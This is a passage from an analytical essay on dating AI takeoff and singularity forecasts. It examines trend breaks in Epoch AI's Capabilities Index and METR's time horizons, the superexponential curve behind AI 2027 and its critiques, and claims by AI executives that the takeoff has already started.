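No large economy has kept up growth of 30 percent a year. A lower threshold of 10 percent would still be far above any rate the world economy has sustained. China grew at close to 10 percent for about three decades, but largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

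How much earlier the lower line gives a date depends on the model:

| Model | Time between 10% and 30% growth |
|---|---|
| Roodman's equation without its random shocks | 12 years |
| Type I explosion, with technology improving by 2% a year | 63 years |
| Hanson's next mode, doubling every 2.3 weeks | About 1 year |

In Roodman's equation, the growth rate is close to 1/(0.55 × years left before the blow-up), so growth reaches 10 percent about 19 years before the blow-up and 30 percent about seven years before. If the blow-up is in 2047, growth reaches 10 percent in 2028 and 30 percent in 2040. Davidson's date of 2043 comes from the full model, which includes shocks. In the Type I case, sA has to rise from 8 to 28 percent, which takes 63 years if technology improves by 2 percent a year. Hanson's transition is so abrupt that the choice of threshold hardly matters.

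A lower threshold also makes a forecast easier to test. World output was growing by about 3 percent a year in late 2026, so growth would have to more than triple within two years to reach 10 percent by 2028. If it doesn't, Roodman's curve will have missed its first threshold nearly two decades before the date when it goes to infinity.

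## Trend breaks in measures of AI capability

World economic growth hasn't sped up, but AI systems have improved faster since 2024 on the tests researchers use to track them. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, dates the change to April 2024. METR's time horizon has doubled about twice as fast since the start of 2024 as it has over the full period since 2019. Because of these trend breaks, a forecaster who extends the trend has to decide how much past data to use.

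### How to date a change of slope

Suppose someone has measured a quantity y at various times t and suspects that its slope changed at time T. The usual approach is to fit two straight lines that join at T:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T).

The slope is b before T and b + c afterwards. For any T, least squares gives a, b and c. The analyst repeats the fit for many values of T and keeps the T that gives the smallest total squared error. Unlike Kurzweil's knee, this corner doesn't depend on the units.

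Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because c could be zero, so the improvement has to be bigger than chance would produce. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, checks this for a date chosen in advance. Let R₁ be the squared error of a single line, R₂ the squared error of separate lines before and after T, and n the number of data points. The test statistic is

F = [(R₁ − R₂)/2] / [R₂/(n − 4)].

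A large F means that noise alone would rarely improve the fit so much.

The test produces too many false alarms if the analyst chose the date by searching for the largest F. Anyone who tries twenty unrelated dates, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of at least one. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the risk is lower, but still well above 5 percent. In a textbook case with one changing coefficient, correcting for the search raises the statistic needed for significance from about 3.8 to about 8.7. The Bai-Perron test, named after the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, includes a correction of this kind and can find several breaks at unknown dates.

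A one-off jump can look like a change of slope at first. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year and reaches 20 at the end of year 2. If it then jumps by 5 points and continues at the old pace, it reaches 35 at the end of year 3. If it doesn't jump but starts rising by 15 points a year, it also reaches 35. By the end of year 10, the score is 105 in the first case and 140 in the second. A fit made of two lines that have to join can't show a jump, so it will show the jump as a bend, possibly on the wrong date.

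### Epoch's break in April 2024

Most AI benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before the best systems approach full marks, as Epoch AI notes. Its Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks, nearly 40 when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* came out. Indexes of this type usually assume that a system of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty d with probability

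1/(1 + e^(−s(θ − d))),

where s is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. Fitting all the results together puts systems that never took the same test on a single scale. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted two lines joined at each of 5,000 candidate dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period.

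| Result | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |
| Points a year before | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

Epoch describes the change as a 90 percent acceleration, although a ratio of 1.85 is closer to 85 percent.

The corner falls where it does because the record score rose slowly for about a year and then much faster. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the record had risen only to 127.3 by 9 April 2024, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then reached 136.4 in September and 142.3 in December. The slope before the break depends on only six models, four of them released within about three months of each other, and Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023.

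Epoch compared the two lines with a single line using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalize each extra parameter. It counted the break date as a parameter, which partly corrects for having searched for the best date. Two lines scored better on both measures, and also did so in 80 to 90 percent of 2,000 resampled versions of the data, though resampling repeats some points and tends to favor the more complicated model. With the penalty removed, the AIC figures imply a test statistic of about 9.2. That is far above 3.8, the threshold for significance when the date is chosen in advance, but only slightly above 8.7, the threshold after a search. Both thresholds are approximate with only 17 data points.

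This comparison makes a single straight line unlikely, but a smooth curve might fit the data as well as two lines do. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added one observation and repeated the process. This is a tougher test because it judges each curve on data that the analyst had not used to fit it. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three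 times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so Epoch did not name a precise growth rate. Epoch also chose these two groups when reasoning models were already known to have done well, which brings back some of the problem of searching.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the pace of progress at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the supposed break in April. On that date, the trend line for reasoning models is already 4.7 points above the line for other models, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The two lines meet in February 2024 if they are extended backwards. A fit that forces the lines to join will therefore tend to date the change too early, and September is probably a better date than April.

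A misdated score may have added to the error. The original analysis gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024. Epoch's later table lists the May version at 127.2 and the September version at 132.7, so the 132.3 may belong to the September version.

### Could the scale have produced the break?

The index has no natural unit, so the statistical model determines how large each step is. *General capability*, an essay on the problem, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Compressing the scale above the April 2024 score by a factor of 1.85 would turn Epoch's two lines into one, and stretching part of the scale could put a break into a straight series. A break could also stay hidden if the best systems were close to full marks on most benchmarks, because a large gain in ability would then barely change their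 scores.

However, rescaling can't change the order of the systems. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 142.7. GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model in Epoch's data, came out ten weeks later and scored 137.6, and the error ranges don't overlap. The advantage of reasoning models on these benchmarks therefore doesn't depend on the scale, although the claim that progress has been about twice as fast ever since does.

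### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, has a more familiar unit, human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a stricter version, for an 80 percent chance of success. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages their successful times, or relies on estimates where it has no such times. AI systems then attempt each task several times. For each system, METR fits the curve

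P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, that is a tenth of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check, so the horizon doesn't cover every kind of two-hour job. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelance contractors, who take longer than someone who already knows the code.

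In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and gave these doubling times:

| Models released | Old tasks (days) | New tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

Changing the tasks was enough to make progress since 2023 look faster. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and both changes made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The estimated rate of progress since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023.

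These windows overlap, and METR didn't choose them by testing for a break. Epoch AI ran its joined-line search on the time horizon and found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024. That date is close to the arrival of reasoning models, and it also supports dating the index's break to September rather than April.

### Errors at the top of the scale

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and changed older ones less. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, so it has little effect on the doubling time. Using a later METR results file, Poleg gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 since 2023.

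Uncertainty about individual models is much greater. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. When METR instead counted the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results, because the fitted curve became steeper.

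The suite also had few tasks of the lengths needed to measure the leading models. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the time horizons of the leading models of 2025 fell. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and no task was longer than 30 hours. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

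METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026. The same day, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. He adds that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

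### When the horizon reaches a working month

The choice of window strongly affects forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times as long. Reaching a one-month horizon therefore takes 4.97 doublings.

| Window | Doubling time | Wait from November 2025 | Horizon reaches one month |
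|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |

All three rows use the same starting value, the same target and exponential growth, but the earliest and latest dates are almost 18 months apart. A superexponential fit would make the dates earlier.

The starting value matters less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours in METR's corrected data, and starting from that value delays the dates by 11 to 24 days. The model's January confidence interval, 170 to 729 minutes, allows larger shifts. At the middle pace, starting from the low end delays the date by four months, and starting from the high end advances it by five.

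The November results favour the earlier dates. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours when OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026, a one-month horizon would be about two doublings later. It would arrive in April 2027 if each doubling took 110 days, and in October 2027 if each took 196.5 days. Even the later date is well before the July 2028 in the table. But METR changed its tasks again between these measurements, and the 40 hours is based on an imprecise estimate of "about a working week".

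### A new pace, a one-time gain or a narrow measure

The best evidence for a lasting change is that the faster pace has continued. Epoch's index rose roughly in a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, whereas after a one-time jump it would have returned to its old slope. If the new pace lasts, forecasters should leave out the years before 2024, because an average over both periods would underestimate the future pace.

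A temporary cause could still keep progress fast for several years. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post about the January figures, expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because of how developers train reasoning models. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and its successes shape its later behaviour. This training initially used a small part of the computing budget, so developers could increase it much faster than the budget itself. If it starts at 1 percent of the budget, for example, its share can grow at most a hundredfold, and after that the training can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

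*Over eight months of progress in two* makes a similar argument about Claude Mythos Preview's large gain on the index. If Anthropic used an unusual amount of computing power to train the model, later models may improve more slowly. So far there is little sign of a general slowdown. The 110-day doubling time reported in November is longer than 88.6 days, but it was measured on different tasks, and 2027 has not yet begun.

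The third possibility is that the acceleration is confined to the kinds of task tested. Changing METR's task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, so part of the apparent speed-up depends on the choice of tasks. That choice can't explain all of the speed-up, because both figures are far below the 196 days for the whole series. It is harder to tell whether work outside the tests has sped up as well, because the three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's comparison mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

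Epoch's fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a break.

The November update included work that requires more judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in ability at one moment, and only repeated measurements would show how quickly the gap is closing.

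In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on real work inside OpenAI. He finds that the length of task its systems complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and real projects vary more than test tasks. But because he compares growth as well as level, his result is the most direct evidence that the faster trend may not carry over to ordinary research. The dates for tasks that take a working month apply to well-specified software tasks, and Naam's data are a reason to expect that milestone later in everyday work.

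## Blow-up dates fitted to AI measures

The trend breaks in AI capability are shifts from one steady growth rate to another. Some forecasters instead use curves on which each doubling is quicker than the last and the measure becomes infinite at a finite date. One such curve underlies AI 2027, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Another becomes infinite on a Tuesday in 2034. Its creator calculated the time to the millisecond and admits that the exercise is "unhinged".

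### The curve behind AI 2027

In the scenario, AI systems can do all of a leading AI company's coding by March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. To support the timing, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the level they thought a "superhuman coder" would need. Such a system can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

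The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". A straight line on a logarithmic chart represents exponential growth. Eli Lifland gave exponential growth a probability of 45 percent, superexponential growth 45 percent, and a slowdown 10 percent. Nikola Jurkovic gave them 50, 40 and 10 percent, respectively.

In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a share δ, the total time is

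T + T(1 − δ) + T(1 − δ)² + ... = T/δ.

The horizon doubles infinitely many times within T/δ months. The table gives the blow-up time in months for several values.

| First doubling | Each 5% shorter | 8% shorter | 10% shorter | 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 70 | 44 | 35 | 23 |
| 4 months | 80 | 50 | 40 | 27 |
| 4.5 months | 90 | 56 | 45 | 30 |
| 7 months | 140 | 88 | 70 | 47 |

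This is hyperbolic growth. With H₀ as the starting horizon and t* = T/δ, the horizon at time t is

H = H₀/(1 − t/t*)^m, where m = −ln 2/ln(1 − δ).

If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the exponent m is 1 and the curve is the simple hyperbola. If each takes 10 percent less time than the last, m is about 6.6.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability in March 2025 and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. With those values, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. They were forecasting when the horizon would cross a threshold, not when it would become infinite. Lifland put the threshold at ten years of human work, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

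| Horizon | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is about 83 times Jurkovic's. The exponential takes more than two years to rise from the lower threshold to the higher one, but the other curve takes only eight months.

The full forecast adds several adjustments, mainly for AI speeding up AI research. This speed-up makes even the "exponential" case bend upwards when plotted against calendar time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with Lifland's middle values, the full forecast gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doubling times shrink and in September 2028 if they don't.

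### Could a time horizon be infinite?

An infinite population is physically impossible, but an infinite time horizon may not be, because the horizon measures machines relative to people. The AI Futures Project expects that some system will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, in which case the trend would have to reach infinity at some point.

Lifland and Jurkovic themselves questioned this in a footnote. METR scores a system on how often it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person. The 80 percent horizon is infinite only if the success rate stays above 80 percent however long the task, so even a system that beats everyone has a finite horizon if its success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer. In the formula that METR fits to its results, the success rate always falls towards zero as tasks get longer, so the formula would give a finite horizon even for a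 system whose success rate levelled off at 90 percent.

By December 2025 Lifland had become more confident. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), he imagines human programmers sped up a hundredfold, who can make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and they can tell when they have succeeded, their chance of finishing the task is

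1 − (1 − p)^100.

This is above 80 percent whenever p is more than about 1.6 percent, so they could reliably finish a task that 98 programmers in 100 would fail. The example makes an infinite horizon plausible, but it assumes that p doesn't fall towards zero on longer tasks. It also assumes that someone can recognise success, which may be most of the difficulty in a ten-year project.

Lifland also argues that longer tasks draw on more general skills. A two-minute task mostly tests specialised knowledge, while a project lasting months repeatedly requires planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long project to another, so increasing task length from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than increasing it from one minute to two. Lifland guessed that the effect would become substantial for tasks lasting between weeks and months. Redwood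 Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that software tasks with easily checked results are already well into this phase, because an AI system can keep finding and repairing its own errors.

Neither argument leads to a figure of 10 percent. The horizon could also grow almost exponentially until shortly before it became infinite. Lifland considers this conceivable but expects a smoother acceleration.

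### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym, published a long critique of the forecast in June 2025. One objection follows directly from the formula, because T/δ doesn't contain the starting horizon. Lowering the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds leaves the blow-up in December 2028. The curve reaches ten years of work only eight months later than before, whereas the exponential would need another 13 years. For titotal, this was a sign that the choice of curve had largely settled the answer.

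The reply to titotal is that the starting horizon and the starting doubling time should change together. If doublings get easier as systems improve, a much weaker system should start with a much longer doubling. Suppose a doubling takes five months at a horizon of 15 minutes. Under the 10 percent rule, it would have taken about 40 months at a horizon of one millisecond. The blow-up would then have been more than 33 years away, compared with about four years if the doubling time had been kept at five months.

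That deals with the nanosecond example, but the date still depends on the length of the first doubling and the 10 percent figure, which are both hard to know. Lifland and Jurkovic had data for the first doubling, but estimates ranged from 2.5 to 7 months depending on the window and benchmark. They chose the 10 percent by judgement and at first treated it as exact. Lifland added an uncertainty range in May.

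titotal also ran the forecast backwards, since a rule about doublings describes the past as well as the future. The superexponential version matched METR's earlier results poorly. Much of the mismatch came from a programming error in the part of the model that estimates how much AI speeds up research. The speed-up was meant to rise from 1.1 times in 2025 to 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of those two figures, 3.06. Lifland had intended to average only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives 1.87. Run backwards, the faulty version had AI slowing research down in earlier years.

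Correcting the error delayed the forecast by nine months and greatly improved the match with the past. Lifland and his colleagues attributed the improvement largely to luck, because they hadn't run this test before publishing.

A rough version of the test leaves out research speed-ups. METR's 80 percent horizon for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, was two seconds. Projected back from a 15-minute horizon, the 10 percent rule reaches two seconds in mid-2019, a year too early. An exponential with a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months reaches it in late 2021, about a year and a half too late. One old and doubtful measurement isn't enough to choose between them, and the forecasters think GPT-3's true horizon was shorter than two seconds.

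The best-known chart of the forecast, on the AI 2027 website, showed a curve on which each doubling was supposedly 15 percent easier than the last, although the model used 10 percent. The curve came from a separate, simplified calculation, which contained another bug. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, later pointed out that new AI systems were falling on the curve. The group has since apologised for the bug and conceded that the new systems' results were mostly evidence that doublings were fast, not that they were getting shorter.

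With Lifland's settings, the corrections together moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The model's probability of one existing by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. Lifland's own median was already 2030 when the forecast came out, because he also allowed for factors outside the model. He still disagreed with titotal about the shape of the curve and thought the 45 percent probability he had given superexponential growth was too low.

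### An infinity without a date

The model that AI Futures Project released in December 2025 keeps the shrinking doublings but measures them in effective compute instead of months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If the first doubling takes c tenfold increases in effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as many as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after c/(1 − d) tenfold increases. Lifland's middle value for d is 0.92, so the total is 12.5 times what the first doubling takes.

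The blow-up therefore happens at a particular level of effective compute, and its date depends on how soon developers reach it. If effective compute grew steadily and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 56 months. At half that growth rate, it would take 112 months. The model projects that growth in computing power and research staff will slow, and it accounts for research getting harder. Its dates for the full automation of coding are three to five years later than those of the 2025 forecast, mainly because it projects less help from AI before then.

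Lifland also tried to choose d by estimating how much harder longer projects are. His estimates implied that the curve accelerates too early, at short horizons, but he found no equally simple curve that fit them better. A d of 0.7 fit past data poorly.

The choice of curve still has a large effect. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the shrinking doubling times with a constant one, which makes the curve a pure exponential, delays the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Setting that constant to the recent doubling time of about four months brings the date back to 2030, even though an exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date.

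Kokotajlo doubted that the recent speed-up was the start of a blow-up. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to become infinite, and the growth of reinforcement learning was a simpler explanation. He still thought it possible that this was the "ominous uptick" to expect a year or two before horizons shoot to infinity. He also worried that METR might stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and to time, and that nobody could then tell a blow-up from steady growth. In August 2026, AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) still covered the question of when time horizons go infinite.

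### A Tuesday in 2034

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, uses real calculations to make fun of such dates. The blog post fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a dollar buys
- the gaps between major model releases
- the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour posted on the preprint server arXiv in the previous twelve months
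- the share of code that Copilot, an AI coding assistant, writes

Each measure y gets a curve of the form

y = k/(t* − t) + c,

with its own k and c but the same blow-up date t*. For any given date, ordinary linear regression finds the best k and c. Pedersen tried many dates and compared the fits.

For all five measures together, a later date always fitted better. To see why, set k = b(t*)² and c = a − bt*, and measure time from the start of the data. The curve then becomes

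y = a + bt + bt²/t* + ...

The first two terms form a straight line, and the rest shrink as the blow-up date t* moves later. With five years of data, the curvature from those later terms adds about 5 percent to the total rise if the blow-up comes after 100 years, and about half a percent if it comes after 1,000. If the data follow a straight line, the fit keeps improving as the blow-up date moves later, so the search stops at the latest date allowed, and the result reflects that limit rather than the data.

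Pedersen therefore counted a measure only if its own fit was best at some finite date and got worse for later dates. Four of the five measures failed this test, so the 2034 date comes entirely from the fifth, the number of papers about emergent behaviour.

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people get excited about them ever faster, but the claim about machines doesn't follow from the fits. Pedersen fitted a straight line to the logarithm of tokens per dollar, which means exponential growth. MMLU scores and Copilot's share can't exceed 100 percent, so neither could grow to infinity. The post also leaves out METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index, both of which have sped up. The paper count may also be a poor measure of excitement, since it would rise if researchers simply wrote more AI papers of every kind.

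Pedersen removed each measure in turn and repeated the fit, a check that many serious forecasts lack. Without the papers, the date jumped to the edge of the search range. Removing any other measure left the date unchanged. Copilot could not have affected the date because it had only two data points, and a curve with two free constants can pass through both whatever the date.

A reader then found that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond. The scores had no influence on the date, so the fact that it didn't change is no reason to trust it more.

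Pedersen's date includes milliseconds because the computer returns the same answer for the same numbers and can print any number of digits. Pedersen also gives a 95 percent interval, found by moving the date until the fit becomes clearly worse. Like von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years, this interval depends on the curve having the right shape.

### Simpler curves and other starting points

Pedersen's rule can distinguish a hyperbola from a straight line, but not from an exponential, which also bends upwards. For example, a count that doubles every two years grows from 1 to 2 to 4 in four years. The hyperbola 24/(8 − t) − 2, where t is the number of years since the first count, passes through the same three points.

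| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | Infinite |

The curves stay within about 1 percent of each other for the first four years, so a purely exponential series could pass Pedersen's test and get a blow-up date around year 8. Pedersen rejects exponentials because they don't reach infinity at a finite date, which amounts to choosing the curve for the kind of answer it gives. In this example, changing the last value from 4 to 4.1 also moves the blow-up more than four months earlier, so the data can't support a date given to the millisecond.

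titotal made a similar comparison with METR's data, using two curves with three adjustable constants each. They fitted the past about equally well. The one with shrinking doublings became infinite before 2030, when the other had a horizon of only a few months. Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many different curves fit the data and said they liked this part of the critique.

The blow-up date also depends on the period the data covers. METR's doubling time was about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. Under the 10 percent rule, the blow-up falls in January 2031 using the longer period and in February 2028 using the shorter one. The AI 2027 forecast relies on a single series, so Pedersen's check would mean leaving out individual AI systems instead of whole measures. The original chart left out the two oldest systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and titotal found that the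 curve looked worse with them included.

New measurements should eventually show whether doubling times are getting shorter. On the curve with a 4.5-month first doubling and the 10 percent rule, the horizon doubles 5.6 times between March 2025 and November 2026, or once every 3.6 months on average. That equals the doubling time reported for METR's November results, but a steady exponential with the same doubling time would fit those results just as well.

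The two curves diverge from here on. Under the 10 percent rule, a doubling that starts in November 2026 takes 2.5 months, and one that starts a year later takes 1.3 months. METR's estimates from January and November 2026 don't show this shortening, although they come from different sets of tasks. If doublings still take more than three months at the end of 2027, the 10 percent curve will have failed a year before its blow-up date.

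## Claims that the takeoff has already begun

Most singularity dates are forecasts, but since 2025 some people who run AI companies have said that the change is already under way. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made related claims in 2026. Claims about the present should be easier to check than forecasts, but only if readers know what evidence would count against them.

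### Slow and fast takeoffs

In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow used "take-off" for the two or three decades in which a country industrialises. Writers on AI use the word for the passage from roughly human-level machines to far more capable ones. Vinge distinguished hard takeoffs from soft ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished fast takeoffs, which last minutes to days, from slow ones, which last decades or centuries. Dating such a takeoff requires deciding when machines reached the human level.

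In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Output must grow 19 percent a year to double in four years. At the recent pace of about 3 percent, it doubles in 23 years.

A slow takeoff in this sense can still come early. If output follows the hyperbola 1/(2040 − t), where t is the year, it doubles between 2032 and 2036, then doubles again in the one year from 2038 to 2039. That is a slow takeoff, even though the curve goes to infinity in 2040. An economy that grew by 3 percent a year until 2070 and then doubled in twelve months would have a fast takeoff three decades later. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to bring large effects sooner, because AI systems much less capable than a superintelligence would already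 be speeding up the economy.

The test provides little evidence about whether a takeoff has begun. If the four-year doubling had started with Altman's post in June 2025, output would have to double by June 2029. After a year and a half of 3 percent annual growth, output would have to grow about 30 percent a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, for the remaining two and a half years. But a takeoff in AI research could begin years before the economy speeds up, so a failure to double by that date wouldn't prove Altman wrong.

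### Past the event horizon

Altman also wrote that "we are past the event horizon". In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can get back out. A person falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. Altman may have meant that there is no way back. That would be false if companies or governments could still stop the development of AI, and a growth curve can't show whether they could.

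Altman might instead have meant the limit of prediction, as in what Yudkowsky calls the event-horizon school. In that case, the dated predictions in the rest of his post undermine the claim. He expected systems that can "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and thought robots that can do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. These predictions can fail, but they don't test whether a takeoff has started, since steady exponential progress could produce both the systems and the robots.

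Altman's evidence for a takeoff is that AI tools already help people build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that it isn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. He also described technological progress as a long exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". An exponential looks like that from every point, so it has no place where a takeoff starts, just as it has no place for Kurzweil's knee.

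Elsewhere in the post, Altman wrote that the rate of progress will keep accelerating, which is a testable version of his claim. If AI tools are shortening the time each further improvement takes, the growth rate of AI capability should rise by more than extra spending on chips and staff can explain.

Some press reports overstated Altman's claim. Fortune (2025) described the event horizon as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself" and suggested that new research might support Altman. McKay's headline, *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, attributes to Altman a declaration he hadn't made. He had written that the singularity "happens bit by bit", which makes it hard to say when it has arrived.

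### The statements of 2026

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said in 2026 that the world had entered the singularity. Whether this claim is false depends on which of Sandberg's nine meanings of "singularity" applies. If a singularity requires a superhuman machine, a list of important tasks that people still do better than machines would refute the claim. If it means infinite progress, any finite measurement of progress refutes the claim. If it only means very fast change, almost no evidence could refute the claim.

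In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at building their successors. He could be wrong about the speedup or about its cause.

The first claim is that progress sped up in the summer of 2026. It would be false if capability measures that include the new models didn't rise faster from that point. The public evidence doesn't show a clear break, either in Epoch AI's index up to June 2026 or in METR's November measurements. But a change of slope could easily go unnoticed in a few months of data, and Amodei may have been judging by models that Anthropic had not released.

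The second claim is that AI doing research helped cause the speed-up. This would be false if progress would have sped up just as much without it, for example because companies had bought more computing power. Even a very steep capability curve can't show whether AI research contributed.

Amodei's choice of words adds some confusion. In the same month, he called the development of AI "exponential" and said this was a warning sign, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning* (2026). He had already used the word in the title of *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Strictly, exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a drastic speed-up would depart from it. He may have used the word loosely.

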